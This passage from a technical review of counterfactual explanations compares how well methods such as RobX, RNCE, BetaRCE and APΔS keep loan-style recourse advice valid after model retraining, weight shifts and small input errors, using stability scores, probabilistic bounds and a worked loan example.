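| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |
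| RobX, strict threshold | 100.0% (2.62) | 100.0% (2.32) | 100.0% (1.30) | 100.0% (1.37) |

RobX, RNCE and BetaRCE did well in every family as well as on average. Across all combinations of dataset and family, RobX stayed at or above 99.4%, RNCE at or above 95%, and BetaRCE above 91%. RobX's strict threshold was not worth the extra change it required. On HELOC, people would have to move 43% further to meet it than to meet the moderate threshold, which had already reached 100.0%.

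Gaining the last few points of robustness can require a much greater distance. On HELOC, APΔS reached 94.7% at a distance of 0.36, and RobX needed 0.96 to reach 100.0%. A lender would have to choose between asking every applicant to move more than two and a half times as far and having about one in 20 follow the advice and still be refused. Greater distance does not ensure robustness, however. The nearest record on HELOC is almost as far away as RNCE's counterfactuals, but 16 points less robust.

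APΔS's weak result on Breast Cancer may have more to do with its calibration than with the method. Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated the weight shifts for that dataset from an update pool of only 57 records, split into eight batches of up to eight records. The optimiser moves a weight by at most roughly 0.001 per batch, so the largest possible shift was about 0.008, and the measured shifts were between 0.0075 and 0.0077. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the size of the pool. On Wine Quality and HELOC, where the pools are more than ten times as large, the estimated shifts were between 0.034 and 0.050 and about 95% of the counterfactuals survived.

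The certificates also predicted survival poorly. On Breast Cancer, a separate check certified 85.9% of the requested APΔS counterfactuals, and 58.5% survived. On Wine Quality, it certified 78.0%, and 95.7% survived. This does not contradict the certificates, which cover only small random shifts in the weights. Similarly, RNCE's certificate does not guarantee its high survival rate under retraining, which is an experimental result.

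RobX's near-perfect scores may not carry over to other kinds of models. Forel and colleagues tested it on random forests for Spambase, their only dataset with purely continuous features, and found that it did not produce robust counterfactuals. Spambase has 57 features and was also the hardest dataset for their own method. The 2026 benchmark uses only small neural networks as base models, and its datasets have at most 30 features.

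The benchmark has other limits. All its features are numeric, every task has two classes, and counterfactuals may change any feature. It does not measure plausibility, so it cannot show whether the counterfactuals that remain valid describe realistic people. It also changes one thing at a time. Seven of the eight families keep the base model's random seed, whereas a lender that retrains on new records may well change the seed too.

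### Choosing the changed models

The change families should match the update the lender expects. If the lender refits its model every quarter, the evaluator can add recent records and change the seed in the same run. If the lender must delete customers' data on request, the evaluator can delete records at random. If the lender plans to use a new type of model, the changed models should include that type.

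Hamman and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with 1% of the training records deleted and new starting weights. On HELOC, 50.3% of their nearest records survived, compared with 83.1% in the table above. These figures give very different impressions of the baseline, but the networks and data preparation also differ, so combining the two changes explains at most part of the gap.

A lender that has kept its old models can also check whether the simulated changes are about the right size. If last year's model and this year's make different decisions for 4% of the same applicants, a family of simulated changes that alters only 1% of decisions is too mild. Matching the size is not enough, because two families that alter the same share of decisions can invalidate different counterfactuals.

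The test should exclude changed models that the lender would never use. The evaluator can set a minimum accuracy for the models, but must do so before seeing which counterfactuals remain valid.

Real shifts in the data are harder to repeat than changes of random seed. An evaluator with one dataset from 1978 and another from 1980 can train 100 models on resampled 1980 records, but all of them reflect the same two years of change. Testing counterfactuals on these models gives a precise estimate of their robustness to that shift, but only weak evidence about their robustness to the next one.

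The cut-off can also change while the model stays the same. A lender with a fixed budget may accept only the highest scores, so the cut-off rises when stronger applicants arrive. Testing the frozen counterfactuals at a few higher cut-offs requires no retraining.

### How many changed models to use

The number of models to test on depends on whether the evaluator wants to judge a method or an individual counterfactual. Forel and colleagues tested each counterfactual on a single new forest, and repeated the procedure 40 times with five people each. This is a reasonable way to estimate an average, but it gives almost no information about the advice given to any one person.

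If a counterfactual has survival probability p, the chance that k independently drawn models all accept it is p^k. If all 25 of 25 models accept it, the evaluator can rule out a survival probability below about 89% with 95% confidence, because 0.887²⁵ is about 0.05. Ruling out a probability below 95% with the same confidence takes 59 models, and ruling out one below 99% takes 299. The target in APΔS is a survival probability of at least 99.5% with 99.9% confidence, which takes 1,378 models. This is feasible only because APΔS shifts the weights of an existing network instead of training a new one each time.

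An average over hundreds of counterfactuals needs far fewer changed models, so extra computing time is better spent on more base models.

### Average, worst case and the range between

An average of 75% can mean that every applicant has a one-in-four chance of refusal, or that a quarter of applicants are certain to be refused and the rest are certain to be accepted. Reporting the share of counterfactuals that every changed model accepts helps distinguish the two cases. In the loan example, the average over the three points is 67%, but only B passes all four models, so the share is a third.

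The worst case is stricter but depends on how many models the evaluator tries, because adding a model can lower it and never raise it. Noorani, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures*, propose a measure that can be adjusted between the average and the worst case. Define the loss of a model f as 1 − f(x′), so that a confident acceptance has a loss near 0. The entropic risk is

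(1/θ) · ln(average over the models of e^(θ · loss))

where θ is a positive number that the user chooses. The exponential gives high losses extra weight. When θ is close to 0 the result is close to the average loss, and as θ grows it approaches the loss under the worst model. For the four changed loan models, it gives the following values.

| Point | Models that accept | Average loss | θ = 1 | θ = 10 | Worst case |
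|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 4 | 0.527 | 0.528 | 0.538 | 0.589 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 0.220 | 0.221 | 0.226 | 0.269 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 0.216 | 0.258 | 0.552 | 0.690 |

By average loss, C is slightly better than B, because three of the models accept it with high confidence. At θ = 1, B is better. At θ = 10, C is worse than A, although three models accept C and only one accepts A. This is because the measure uses the models' scores, and the models that refuse A do so only narrowly. An applicant refused by a narrow margin still doesn't get the loan, so an evaluator should report the share of acceptances next to the risk.

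Noorani and colleagues use the measure to generate counterfactuals by requiring the risk to be below a limit. On HELOC, with an ensemble of 20 networks, the ordinary closest counterfactuals had an average l1 cost of 0.89 and were valid on 76% of the networks. With θ = 1 and a limit of 0.1, the cost rose to 1.39 and validity to 97%. The researchers used the same 20 networks to find the counterfactuals and to test them. This suits their problem, in which the ensemble is fixed and known in advance, but it does not show how the counterfactuals would perform on new models.

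A high θ did not clearly help in these results. On HELOC, θ = 0.1 with a limit of 0.1 gave 97% acceptance at a cost of 1.38, and θ = 10 with a limit of 0.5 gave 95% at 1.37. Acceptance also varied more from person to person at the higher θ. Halving the ensemble to 10 networks made little difference. The paper's text describes an increase in validity, but its table shows values that are unchanged or one point lower.

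For most evaluations, three results are easier to interpret than a risk with a chosen θ: the average for each change family, the result for the worst family, and the share of counterfactuals that pass every model.

### Why no counterfactual can survive everything

For any counterfactual, there is a possible model that makes it invalid. The proof by Dutta and colleagues for tree ensembles concerns drastic changes to the model, but Hamman and colleagues proved a similar result for targeted changes, which can be tiny. Someone can construct a model that is identical to the original almost everywhere but gives the opposite answer at and around the counterfactual. In the loan example, this could be the base model changed to reject applicants within a small circle around B. It would agree with the base model on practically every real applicant, so even a disagreement close to 0% does not guarantee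 that a particular counterfactual remains valid.

Both groups reply that they mean only ordinary retraining, such as with a new seed or slightly different data, which is not aimed at anyone's counterfactual. Hamman and colleagues call a change "naturally-occurring" if the average output of the changed models equals the original model's output at every point, no changed model is steeper than a fixed limit, and the changed models' outputs differ little from one another where there are real data.

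The first condition does not seem to hold for the closest counterfactuals. Their base score is 0.5 or just above, so about half of them would survive if the changed models' scores were spread evenly around it. In the same paper, of the counterfactuals with the lowest l2 cost, 13.5% survived new starting weights on HELOC, 19.7% on CTG and 26.6% on German Credit. As with the random forests, the search probably finds points that the base model scores higher than a typical retrained model does. The guarantee based on these conditions is therefore safer for points well inside the target class than for points at its edge.

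Retraining can also target counterfactuals unintentionally, because people who follow the advice end up near their counterfactuals and their later repayments or defaults become training data. If many applicants reach A and then default, a retrained model will learn to refuse applicants at A. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) requires that the updated model still accept everyone for whom the advice worked under the original model, whatever share of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. Simulating this retraining requires assuming whether people who follow the advice become more likely to repay, which the old data may not reveal.

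### Whether survival is desirable

Some counterfactuals should fail when a model is retrained. For example, the second version of the German Credit data corrects coding errors in the first, so a model retrained on it should reject any counterfactual that relied on one of those errors. A counterfactual should also fail if it recommends an income that the lender used to accept, but rising defaults in the applicant's industry have shown that this income is no longer enough. High validity after such a change could mean that the advice was sound, or that the new model has learned too little from the new data.

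To separate failures caused by chance from those caused by new information, an evaluator can retrain the model with new seeds on both the old data, as a control, and the new data. Failures in the control are due to chance, because the data hasn't changed. If 30% of the counterfactuals fail in the control and 45% fail on the new data, the additional 15 points are a rough estimate of the failures caused by new information. Better explanations could prevent many of the chance failures. When new information causes the failure, the lender has to decide whether it should still approve people who have already made the changes it suggested.

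Upadhyay and colleagues argue that a lender must be able to honour its advice, so they make the counterfactual robust to retraining. This requires the applicant to make larger changes. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects to placing this burden on the applicant and finds that doing so also widens disparities between groups. The paper proposes that developers choose, from equally good updated models, one that keeps earlier advice valid.

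Suppose the four changed loan models are equally accurate. If the lender picks 9u + 11v − 7.9, all three counterfactuals remain valid, including A, and nobody has to move further than the original advice required. To make this choice, the lender has to keep a record of its past counterfactuals, and the approach only works if one of the accurate models keeps them valid. When the lender can choose between updated models, an evaluator should report the share of counterfactuals that survive under the best model as well as the average share.

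## Scores that predict survival from the current model

A lender advising an applicant today cannot yet test its advice on the future model. It could train stand-ins, as in the previous section, but that isn't an option for an auditor who can only query the lender's model. A search that compares thousands of candidates also needs a test that takes a fraction of a second. Several researchers have therefore proposed scores that use only the current model and are intended to predict which counterfactuals will survive retraining.

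The simplest score is the base probability. Dutta and colleagues expect a counterfactual with a higher probability to be safer, but they note that the output of a tree ensemble moves in jumps, so a point with a high output can have neighbours with low ones. They also consider the output less trustworthy where it varies a lot within a small region. Jiang and colleagues also report in their survey that a high probability may not be enough for complex non-linear models.

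### Averaging over the neighbourhood

The counterfactual stability score of Dutta and colleagues takes the neighbours into account. The program draws K random points around the counterfactual x′, adding to each feature a Gaussian (bell-curve) error with standard deviation σ. It runs all K points through the base model f and computes

S(x′) = mean of the K outputs − standard deviation of the K outputs

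Suppose five points around A have outputs of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so A's score is 0.36. If five points around B have outputs of 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.82 and 0.78, their mean is 0.80 and their standard deviation is 0.03, so B's score is 0.77. B scores higher because its mean is higher and its standard deviation is lower.

With a very large number of samples, the loan model gives the following scores.

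| Point | Base probability | Score with σ = 0.05 | Score with σ = 0.1 | Changed models that accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 0.818 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 0.989 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 3 of 4 |

Point C has a score near 1, but one of the four changed models classifies it as a refusal. The score uses samples from the base model alone, so it doesn't account for the lack of past applicants near C.

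The score also ranks the three points in the same order as the base probability, as it would for any logistic regression. The random errors shift z by an amount whose distribution is the same everywhere, so the score depends only on z at the counterfactual, and it rises with z above the boundary. Averaging over neighbours can add information only when the model's output is uneven, as it is for tree ensembles and many neural networks.

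Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, object that the score relies on a well-calibrated model, where about 80% of the cases with an output of 0.8, for example, belong to the class. Multiplying all the numbers in the loan formula by 10 leaves the boundary and every decision unchanged but raises A's base probability from 0.525 to 0.731. A score threshold that suits one model may therefore be far too lenient for another that makes the same decisions.

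### Choosing K, σ and the threshold

Dutta and colleagues use K = 1,000 and σ = 0.1 throughout, following practice in research on adversarial examples. A thousand samples are plenty, since the outputs around A have a standard deviation of 0.26, which gives their mean a standard error of only 0.008.

The choice of σ matters more. With a threshold of 0.65, B passes at σ = 0.05 and fails at σ = 0.1. Scaling affects σ as it affects cost and LOF. In the earlier income example, a σ of 0.1 is £20,000 when features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, but £2,000 when they are standardised.

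The number of features also matters, because the errors add up across features. In the 20-feature version of HELOC that Dutta and colleagues use, the average sample is about 0.44 from the counterfactual in straight-line distance. The counterfactuals from FOCUS were on average only 0.17 from their factuals, so the score describes a region much wider than the change the applicant makes.

The researchers suggest setting the threshold τ to a quantile of the scores in the dataset, as in the benchmark described earlier. They used 0.65 on HELOC and 0.93 on German Credit. Alternatively, they suggest raising τ from 0.5 until validity on a small validation set stops improving, which requires some changed models.

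### How RobX uses the score

RobX turns the score into a search that can start from any method's counterfactual.

1. Compute the score of the starting counterfactual and return it if the score is at least τ.
2. Otherwise, find several real records near the counterfactual that the base model accepts and whose scores are at least τ. Dutta and colleagues call these conservative counterfactuals.
3. Move from the starting counterfactual towards each of these records, covering a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each step, and stop as soon as the score reaches τ.
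4. Of the points found in this way, return the one closest to the factual.

Suppose RobX starts at A with σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.6, uses B as its only record, and moves half the remaining distance to B at each step. The score rises from 0.36 to 0.53 after one step and 0.61 after two, so the search stops there, at an income of 0.4775 and savings of 0.4375. The l1 cost of this point is 0.215, compared with 0.11 for A and 0.25 for B, and all four changed models accept it.

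The path may cross a region that the base model rejects. RobX tests the point at each step, so it doesn't return one from that region, and moving towards several records gives it other routes. If τ is very high, there may be no records that pass, and then step 2 fails.

### The bound on failures

Dutta and colleagues also prove a limit on how often a conservative counterfactual can fail. Let Z be the output of a randomly retrained model at the counterfactual, with mean μ and standard deviation V across the possible models. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any random quantity falls at least λ below its mean:

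Pr(Z ≤ μ − λ) ≤ V² / (V² + λ²)

A retrained model rejects the counterfactual when Z is 0.5 or less, so the relevant λ is μ − 0.5. The researchers assume that μ is higher than the stability score, which is at least τ for any counterfactual that passes the test. So λ is greater than τ − 0.5. Because the right-hand side falls as λ rises, putting in the smaller value gives a limit that still holds:

Pr(rejection) ≤ V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²)

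With V = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the limit is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. With τ = 0.65, the value used on HELOC, it is 31%. The limit is loose because it covers every possible distribution, including one in which 31% of the retrained models output exactly 0.5 and the rest output 0.717. If the outputs followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.65, only 6.7% would be below 0.5.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first, that retrained models on average give a higher output than the score, fails at C, where the four changed models have an average output of 0.78, well below the score of 0.93 at σ = 0.1. The second is that V is small wherever there are real records. In the loan example, V is 0.03 at B and 0.28 at C, so the assumption is reasonable at B but useless at C. Because of this second assumption, the theorem applies only to records in the dataset. The points that RobX returns usually lie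 between a record and the starting counterfactual, so strictly the guarantee doesn't cover them.

V is also unknown in practice. Estimating it takes a set of retrained models, and anyone who has those can measure survival directly.

### A penalty for steepness

Hamman and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks, whose outputs change smoothly. Their score replaces the standard deviation with a penalty based on how steep the model can be:

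average over the k samples of [f(x_i) − γ · ‖x′ − x_i‖]

Here ‖x′ − x_i‖ is the straight-line distance from the counterfactual to sample i. The Lipschitz constant γ is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of distance, and it has to hold for the current model and every model that might replace it.

This makes the score very strict. In the loan example, no model's output changes by more than 3.55 per unit of distance, and with σ = 0.1 the samples are on average 0.125 away from the counterfactual, so the penalty is 0.44. B's score is therefore 0.75 − 0.44 = 0.31, although all four changed models accept B. The penalty grows with the number of features because the average distance does. In the researchers' version of HELOC, which has 40 features, that distance is about 0.63. If γ is above 0.8, no counterfactual can score 0.5, even if the model's output is 1 at every sample.

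Because γ is seldom known, the researchers also give a version that a program can compute:

average over the k samples of [f(x_i) − |f(x′) − f(x_i)|]

With the five illustrative outputs used earlier, the relaxed score is 0.375 for A and 0.77 for B, almost the same as the score of Dutta and colleagues. A sample with a higher output than the counterfactual contributes f(x′), and one with a lower output contributes less, so the relaxed score cannot exceed the base probability. Its penalty also cannot exceed the original penalty, because γ limits how much two outputs can differ. The relaxed score therefore tends to be optimistic, and the researchers acknowledge that it lacks the original's guarantee.

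Two algorithms use the relaxed score. T-Rex:I starts from any counterfactual and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the score fastest, until the score reaches τ or the search reaches its step limit (50 on HELOC and 200 on German Credit). If it reaches the limit first, it returns its last point even though the score is still below τ. T-Rex:NN looks for the nearest accepted record whose score reaches τ. It returns nothing if it finds none, so an evaluator has to check its coverage.

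### What more samples can and cannot do

The guarantee for the original score is that a new model's output at the counterfactual is at least the score minus a margin ε, with probability of at least

1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ_m + γ)²σ²))

where γ_m is the steepness limit for the current model. The proof has two steps. Because the new model is not too steep, its output at the counterfactual cannot be far below its own average over the samples. The proof then replaces that average with the current model's average over the same samples, and ε covers the error.

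Part of that error comes from sampling and shrinks as k grows. The rest arises because the new model may have a different true average in this region, and taking more samples does not reduce that difference. The theorem assumes that the difference is smaller than some ε′ for every new model and requires ε to be more than twice ε′.

With k = 1,000, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and both steepness limits equal to 1, the formula bounds the failure probability at about 3 in 100 trillion. This is not a credible failure rate for retraining, because it covers only sampling error, and all the uncertainty about the next model is in ε′. Around C, the average output is 0.97 under the base model but only about 0.36 under the changed model that rejects C. To cover that model, ε′ would have to exceed 0.6 and ε would have to exceed 1.2, which makes the guarantee empty because outputs never exceed 1.

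*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) shows that the guarantee does not extend to small random changes in a network's weights. Many networks set negative values to zero in their hidden units, so the effects of these changes do not cancel out. The average output therefore shifts, which violates the first condition for a naturally-occurring change.

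### The ablation at equal cost

Hamman and colleagues tested what each part of the relaxed score contributes by generating counterfactuals on German Credit with three measures: the base probability alone, the average over the samples, and the full score. They then retrained the network from new starting weights. For the base probability and the full score, the table gives the cost of the counterfactuals and the share that survived.

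| Threshold τ | Plain, l1 | Full, l1 | Plain, l2 | Full, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12, 57.0% | 2.33, 66.9% | 0.54, 32.6% | 0.65, 52.0% |
| 0.6 | 1.48, 61.7% | 2.40, 72.9% | 0.56, 38.9% | 0.68, 61.7% |
| 0.7 | 1.73, 61.3% | 2.90, 72.6% | 0.63, 42.8% | 0.76, 67.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.69, 74.4% | 2.77, 86.0% | 0.68, 61.0% | 0.82, 84.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.24, 79.5% | 3.30, 89.6% | 0.76, 71.0% | 0.91, 89.0% |

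At every threshold, using the full score instead of the base probability keeps more counterfactuals valid, by 10 to 24 percentage points, but also raises their cost. The full score is never higher than the base probability, so the same threshold is a stricter requirement and pushes the counterfactual further into the target class.

At equal cost, the full score has no advantage over the plain probability. The plain probability keeps 79.5% of counterfactuals valid at an l1 cost of 2.24, while the full score keeps 66.9% valid at 2.33. At an l2 cost of 0.76, the plain probability leads 71.0% to 67.0%, and at 0.68 the two are nearly level, at 61.0% and 61.7%. The average without the variability penalty also does well, keeping 73.3% valid at an l2 cost of 0.74.

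This does not establish that the plain probability is better. Raising its threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 slightly lowered the l1 cost but increased survival by 13 percentage points, so some of the gaps may be noise, and the researchers give no standard deviations for this test. The table also includes the plain probability only up to a threshold of 0.9, so it doesn't show whether a higher threshold would match the full score's 89% survival, or at what l1 cost. A fair test would raise each threshold until the average l1 costs match, then compare survival over several base models.

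Dutta and colleagues' results on HELOC support the same conclusion. Raising the cut-off in FOCUS to 0.75 kept 98.9% of the counterfactuals valid at an l1 cost of 1.13, while applying RobX to ordinary FOCUS counterfactuals kept 100% valid at a cost of 1.52. They argue for RobX on the basis of realism as well as survival.

### Certificates over changes to the weights

A certificate covers a defined set of models rather than relying on the shape of the current one. In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024) let every weight of the model vary by up to δ and compute the lowest output that any combination of weights could produce. If that output is at least 0.5, every model in the set accepts the counterfactual.

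In the loan model, changing all three numbers in the formula by δ in the worst direction lowers z by δ(u + v + 1). At B, z is 1.5 and the drop is 1.95δ, so the certificate holds for any δ up to 0.77. The limit is 0.055 for A and 2.0 for C.

| Point | Largest certified δ | Changed models that accept |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.055 | 1 of 4 |
| B | 0.77 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 2.0 | 3 of 4 |

B's certificate covers none of the four changed models, because each changes at least one number by 1 or more, yet all four accept B. C has the widest certificate, but it does not cover the model that rejects C, in which the weight on savings changes by 8. A certificate is correct for the models in its set, but that set may include none of the models that retraining would produce.

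Jiang and colleagues also define a stricter version, which requires every model in the set to still reject the original input. The applicant's z is −1, and the worst change raises it by 1.7δ, so this holds only for δ below 0.59. Above that, some models in the set would accept the applicant even with unchanged features.

In a neural network, a change in one layer affects all the later ones, so the researchers use an exact solver to find the lowest output. The solver represents each hidden unit by its value and a yes-or-no variable for whether the unit is active. If the range of possible outputs includes values on both sides of 0.5, the researchers treat the counterfactual as not robust. With several classes, the lowest output for the target class must be at least as high as the highest output for every other class.

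RNCE applies this test to real records and returns one that passes and is close to the input. It can build the list of passing records once per model, so a typical request took less than a millisecond in the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba.

Exact checking becomes slow for large networks. Marzari and colleagues prove that deciding whether any model in the set rejects a counterfactual is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their method, APΔS, therefore tests n random copies of the network, each with every weight shifted at random by up to δ, and passes the counterfactual only if all n accept it. With n = 1,378, a pass shows with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of such copies would accept the counterfactual.

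APΔS can also find the largest δ that a counterfactual tolerates. It starts with δ at 0.0001 and doubles it until a copy rejects the counterfactual, then narrows the limit by repeated halving. To generate counterfactuals, it fixes δ and lets the search move further from the factual until a candidate passes.

Surviving 99.5% of random shifts is a much weaker property than surviving all of them. In a random shift, the changes to individual weights partly cancel, while in the worst case every weight moves in the harmful direction. If 1,000 weights had equal influence on the output, the worst case would move it more than 20 times as far as 99.5% of random shifts do. This helps explain why Marzari and colleagues could certify larger values of δ than the exact method for the same counterfactuals.

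Retraining the networks with the other half of the data changed at least one weight by more than the certificates covered. The change was 0.27 on the Diabetes data, where the certificates covered 0.11, and 1.28 on a credit dataset, where they covered 0.05. All the counterfactuals from the exact method still survived.

APΔS had a low pass rate in the separate check on Wine Quality, but many of the counterfactuals that failed may still have met the 99.5% target. Kostrzewa and Zięba repeated the test with fresh random copies of the model, and a counterfactual passed only if none of the 1,378 copies rejected it. A counterfactual that survives 99.98% of random shifts has only a 76% chance of passing.

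### Bounds from retrained models

BetaRCE, by Stępka and colleagues, uses other models in addition to the current one. The user describes the expected update, such as a new seed or a resampled dataset, trains k models that way, and uses the same k models for every applicant.

For each candidate, the method starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which assumes almost nothing about the survival probability. It adds 1 to the first parameter for every model that accepts the candidate and 1 to the second for every model that rejects it. The 5th percentile of the resulting distribution is a lower bound on the survival probability with 95% confidence. If all 32 models accept the candidate, the distribution is Beta(32.5, 0.5) and the bound is 94%. With 31 acceptances, the bound drops to 88%, just below a target of 90%. Meeting a target of 99% would take 191 models that all accept the candidate.

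The search starts from another method's counterfactual. It tries random points in a sphere around that counterfactual and halves the radius until none of them passes, then works outwards ring by ring until one does. The search therefore stays close to the original counterfactual, which may not be close to the factual.

The researchers tested BetaRCE on Diabetes and HELOC with survival targets of 80% and 90% under three kinds of update: new architectures, resampled data and new seeds. Average survival reached the target in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was resampled data on HELOC, where survival was 88.0% for a target of 90%. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the confidence level, which allows for some errors. The search may also contribute, because the bound assumes the candidate was chosen before the models were used to test it, but BetaRCE tests many candidates on the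 same models and keeps one that passes. Checking the chosen counterfactual on a second set of models would remove this bias.

The bound covers only the kind of update that the user simulated. In tests on a different kind, survival often still met the target, but it sometimes fell by as much as 4 points when the new models used resampled data.

| Method | Models covered | What it promises | What it needs |
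|---|---|---|---|
| Stability bound of Dutta and colleagues | Any that meet the two assumptions | A limit on the failure rate of real records | Queries to the model and a value for V |
| Lipschitz bound of Hamman and colleagues | Any with limited steepness and a similar local average | Output above the score minus ε, with high probability | Queries, γ and a value for ε′ |
| RNCE | Same architecture, every weight within δ | All of them accept | The weights and an exact solver |
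| APΔS | Same architecture, weights shifted at random within δ | At least 99.5% accept, with 99.9% confidence | The weights and 1,378 random copies per test |
| BetaRCE | Updates of the kind simulated | At least 90% accept, with 95% confidence | 32 retrained models |

### Checking a score against actual survival

These scores and bounds cannot replace a test on changed models, but such a test can show whether a score is good enough to use when no changed models are available. The evaluator computes the score for a set of frozen counterfactuals, trains changed models and records the share of those models for which each counterfactual is still valid.

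Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the counterfactuals by score matches their order by survival. It is 1 if the orders are the same, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a counterfactual's two ranks and n is the number of counterfactuals. In the loan example, the order is C, B, A by stability score and B, C, A by survival. The sum of d² is 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. The base probability also gets 0.5. Any new score should beat that baseline on the same counterfactuals, because the base probability requires only one query.

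The set needs both counterfactuals that survive and ones that fail. If it contains only points that RobX has already approved, almost all of them survive, which leaves little difference in survival for a score to predict. One way to get both kinds is to take several points on the line from each lowest-cost counterfactual to a real accepted record. Points further along usually cost more and survive more often, so a score could look good merely because it rises with distance. To check for this, the evaluator should also compute the correlation among counterfactuals of similar cost.

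A reliability curve shows how survival varies with the stability score. The evaluator groups the counterfactuals by score, for example 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plots each group's average survival. The curve should rise, but it need not follow the diagonal, because the score is not a survival probability. A lender can read off the score at which average survival reaches, say, 95%.

The curve directly tests a method's guaranteed probability of survival. Stępka and colleagues plotted the actual survival of BetaRCE's counterfactuals against the average lower and upper bounds at several targets. On Diabetes and Wine, survival was between the two bounds except for Diabetes with new seeds and a target of 90%, where it was slightly below the average lower bound but still above the target.

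Each kind of update needs its own curve, because a score from the current model is a single number but survival depends on what changes. In the same study, with one fixed setting, 97.0% of RobX's Diabetes counterfactuals stayed valid under new architectures, 92.2% under new seeds and 87.2% under resampled data.

Survival shares for single counterfactuals are noisy. With 25 changed models and a true survival probability of 90%, the standard error is 6 percentage points. This noise lowers the correlation between score and survival share, even for a perfect score. Grouping counterfactuals reduces the noise, but each base model still counts as only one independent run, so the evaluator should draw a separate curve for each base model and check how much the curves vary. The evaluator should then test any threshold chosen from these curves on changed models that were not used to draw them.

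## Testing small changes to the input and to the action taken

The tests so far changed the model, but the next two keep it fixed and slightly change the applicant's numbers. In the first, the applicant follows the advice but slightly misses the recommended values, and the evaluator checks whether the model still accepts the applicant. This test needs only the frozen counterfactual and the base model. In the second, the evaluator requests advice for a nearly identical applicant and measures how much it differs from the original advice. This test runs the search again, so it also tests the method that produces the advice.

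### How often a near miss fails

Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, define the invalidation rate of a counterfactual x′ as

Δ(x′) = average of [h(x′) − h(x′ + e)]

where h is 1 if the model accepts and 0 if it refuses, and e is a random error, usually from a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every feature. For a base-valid counterfactual, h(x′) is 1, so Δ is the share of near misses that the model refuses. If the base model refuses x′ itself, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so the evaluator should leave such candidates out.

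For a linear model, the errors shift z by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The rate is therefore

Δ(x′) = 1 − Φ(z / (σ‖w‖))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. In the loan model, ‖w‖ is √200, or 14.14, so with σ = 0.05 the standard deviation of the shift is 0.707. Point A has z = 0.1, which is 0.14 standard deviations above the boundary, and it fails 44% of the time. Point B is 2.12 standard deviations above and fails 1.7% of the time. Point C, at 6.36, fails about once in 10 billion attempts.

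The formula is only approximate for a curved boundary. Sampling works for any model, and Pawelczyk and colleagues draw 10,000 errors for each counterfactual.

A point exactly on a straight boundary fails half the time, however small the errors are. The measured failure rates for low-cost counterfactuals are close to this. With σ = 0.1 and features scaled between 0 and 1, Wachter counterfactuals failed 43% to 50% of the time across three datasets and two types of model.

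PROBE, Pawelczyk and colleagues' method, lets the user choose the acceptable invalidation rate. With a target of 35%, its counterfactuals failed 24% to 35% of the time, at 1.2 to 4.8 times the l1 cost of the Wachter ones. In their introduction, Pawelczyk and colleagues describe PROBE as lower in cost and more robust than two earlier robust methods. For logistic regression, their results against ROAR support the claim about cost but not the one about robustness. ROAR had an invalidation rate of zero on all three datasets, at 2.3 to 4.7 times the cost of PROBE.

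In the loan model, an applicant who changes only income needs a rise of 0.10 to reach the boundary, 0.216 for a failure rate of 5% and 0.265 for a failure rate of 1%. Most of the rise beyond 0.10 is therefore needed to lower the failure rate to 5%.

### Choosing realistic errors

Using the same σ for every feature is convenient but seldom realistic. On the income scale used earlier, σ = 0.05 means an applicant typically misses the target by £10,000. If σ is instead 0.01 for income and 0.03 for savings, the shift in z has a standard deviation of √((10 × 0.01)² + (10 × 0.03)²), or 0.316. A then fails 38% of the time and B about once in a million.

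Errors can also move together, since somebody who earns less than planned will probably save less too. If both errors in the loan example have σ = 0.05 and always move together, B's failure rate rises from 1.7% to 6.7%. Failure rates also rise when applicants tend to fall short of the target. If they end up 0.05 below the income target on average and the errors are otherwise independent, A fails 71% of the time and B 7.9%.

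The wording of the advice determines which errors matter. Suppose the lender has recorded an income of 0.30, but the true figure is 0.28. An applicant who follows the advice to "earn 0.11 more" reaches 0.39 and is refused, while one who follows the advice to "reach 0.41" gets the loan. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf, 2021) uses the first wording so that uncertainty about the starting point carries over to the result.

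Adding small Gaussian noise makes no sense for categorical features such as home ownership, which have no values in between. An evaluator can add noise only to the numerical features, then run a separate test that undoes one recommended change of category at a time. Many counterfactuals will fail this test, but it identifies which of these changes are necessary to reach the desired outcome.

### The smallest miss that breaks the advice

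Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues search for the smallest harmful error instead of using a random one. In the loan model, this error has length z/‖w‖, the straight-line distance from the counterfactual to the boundary.

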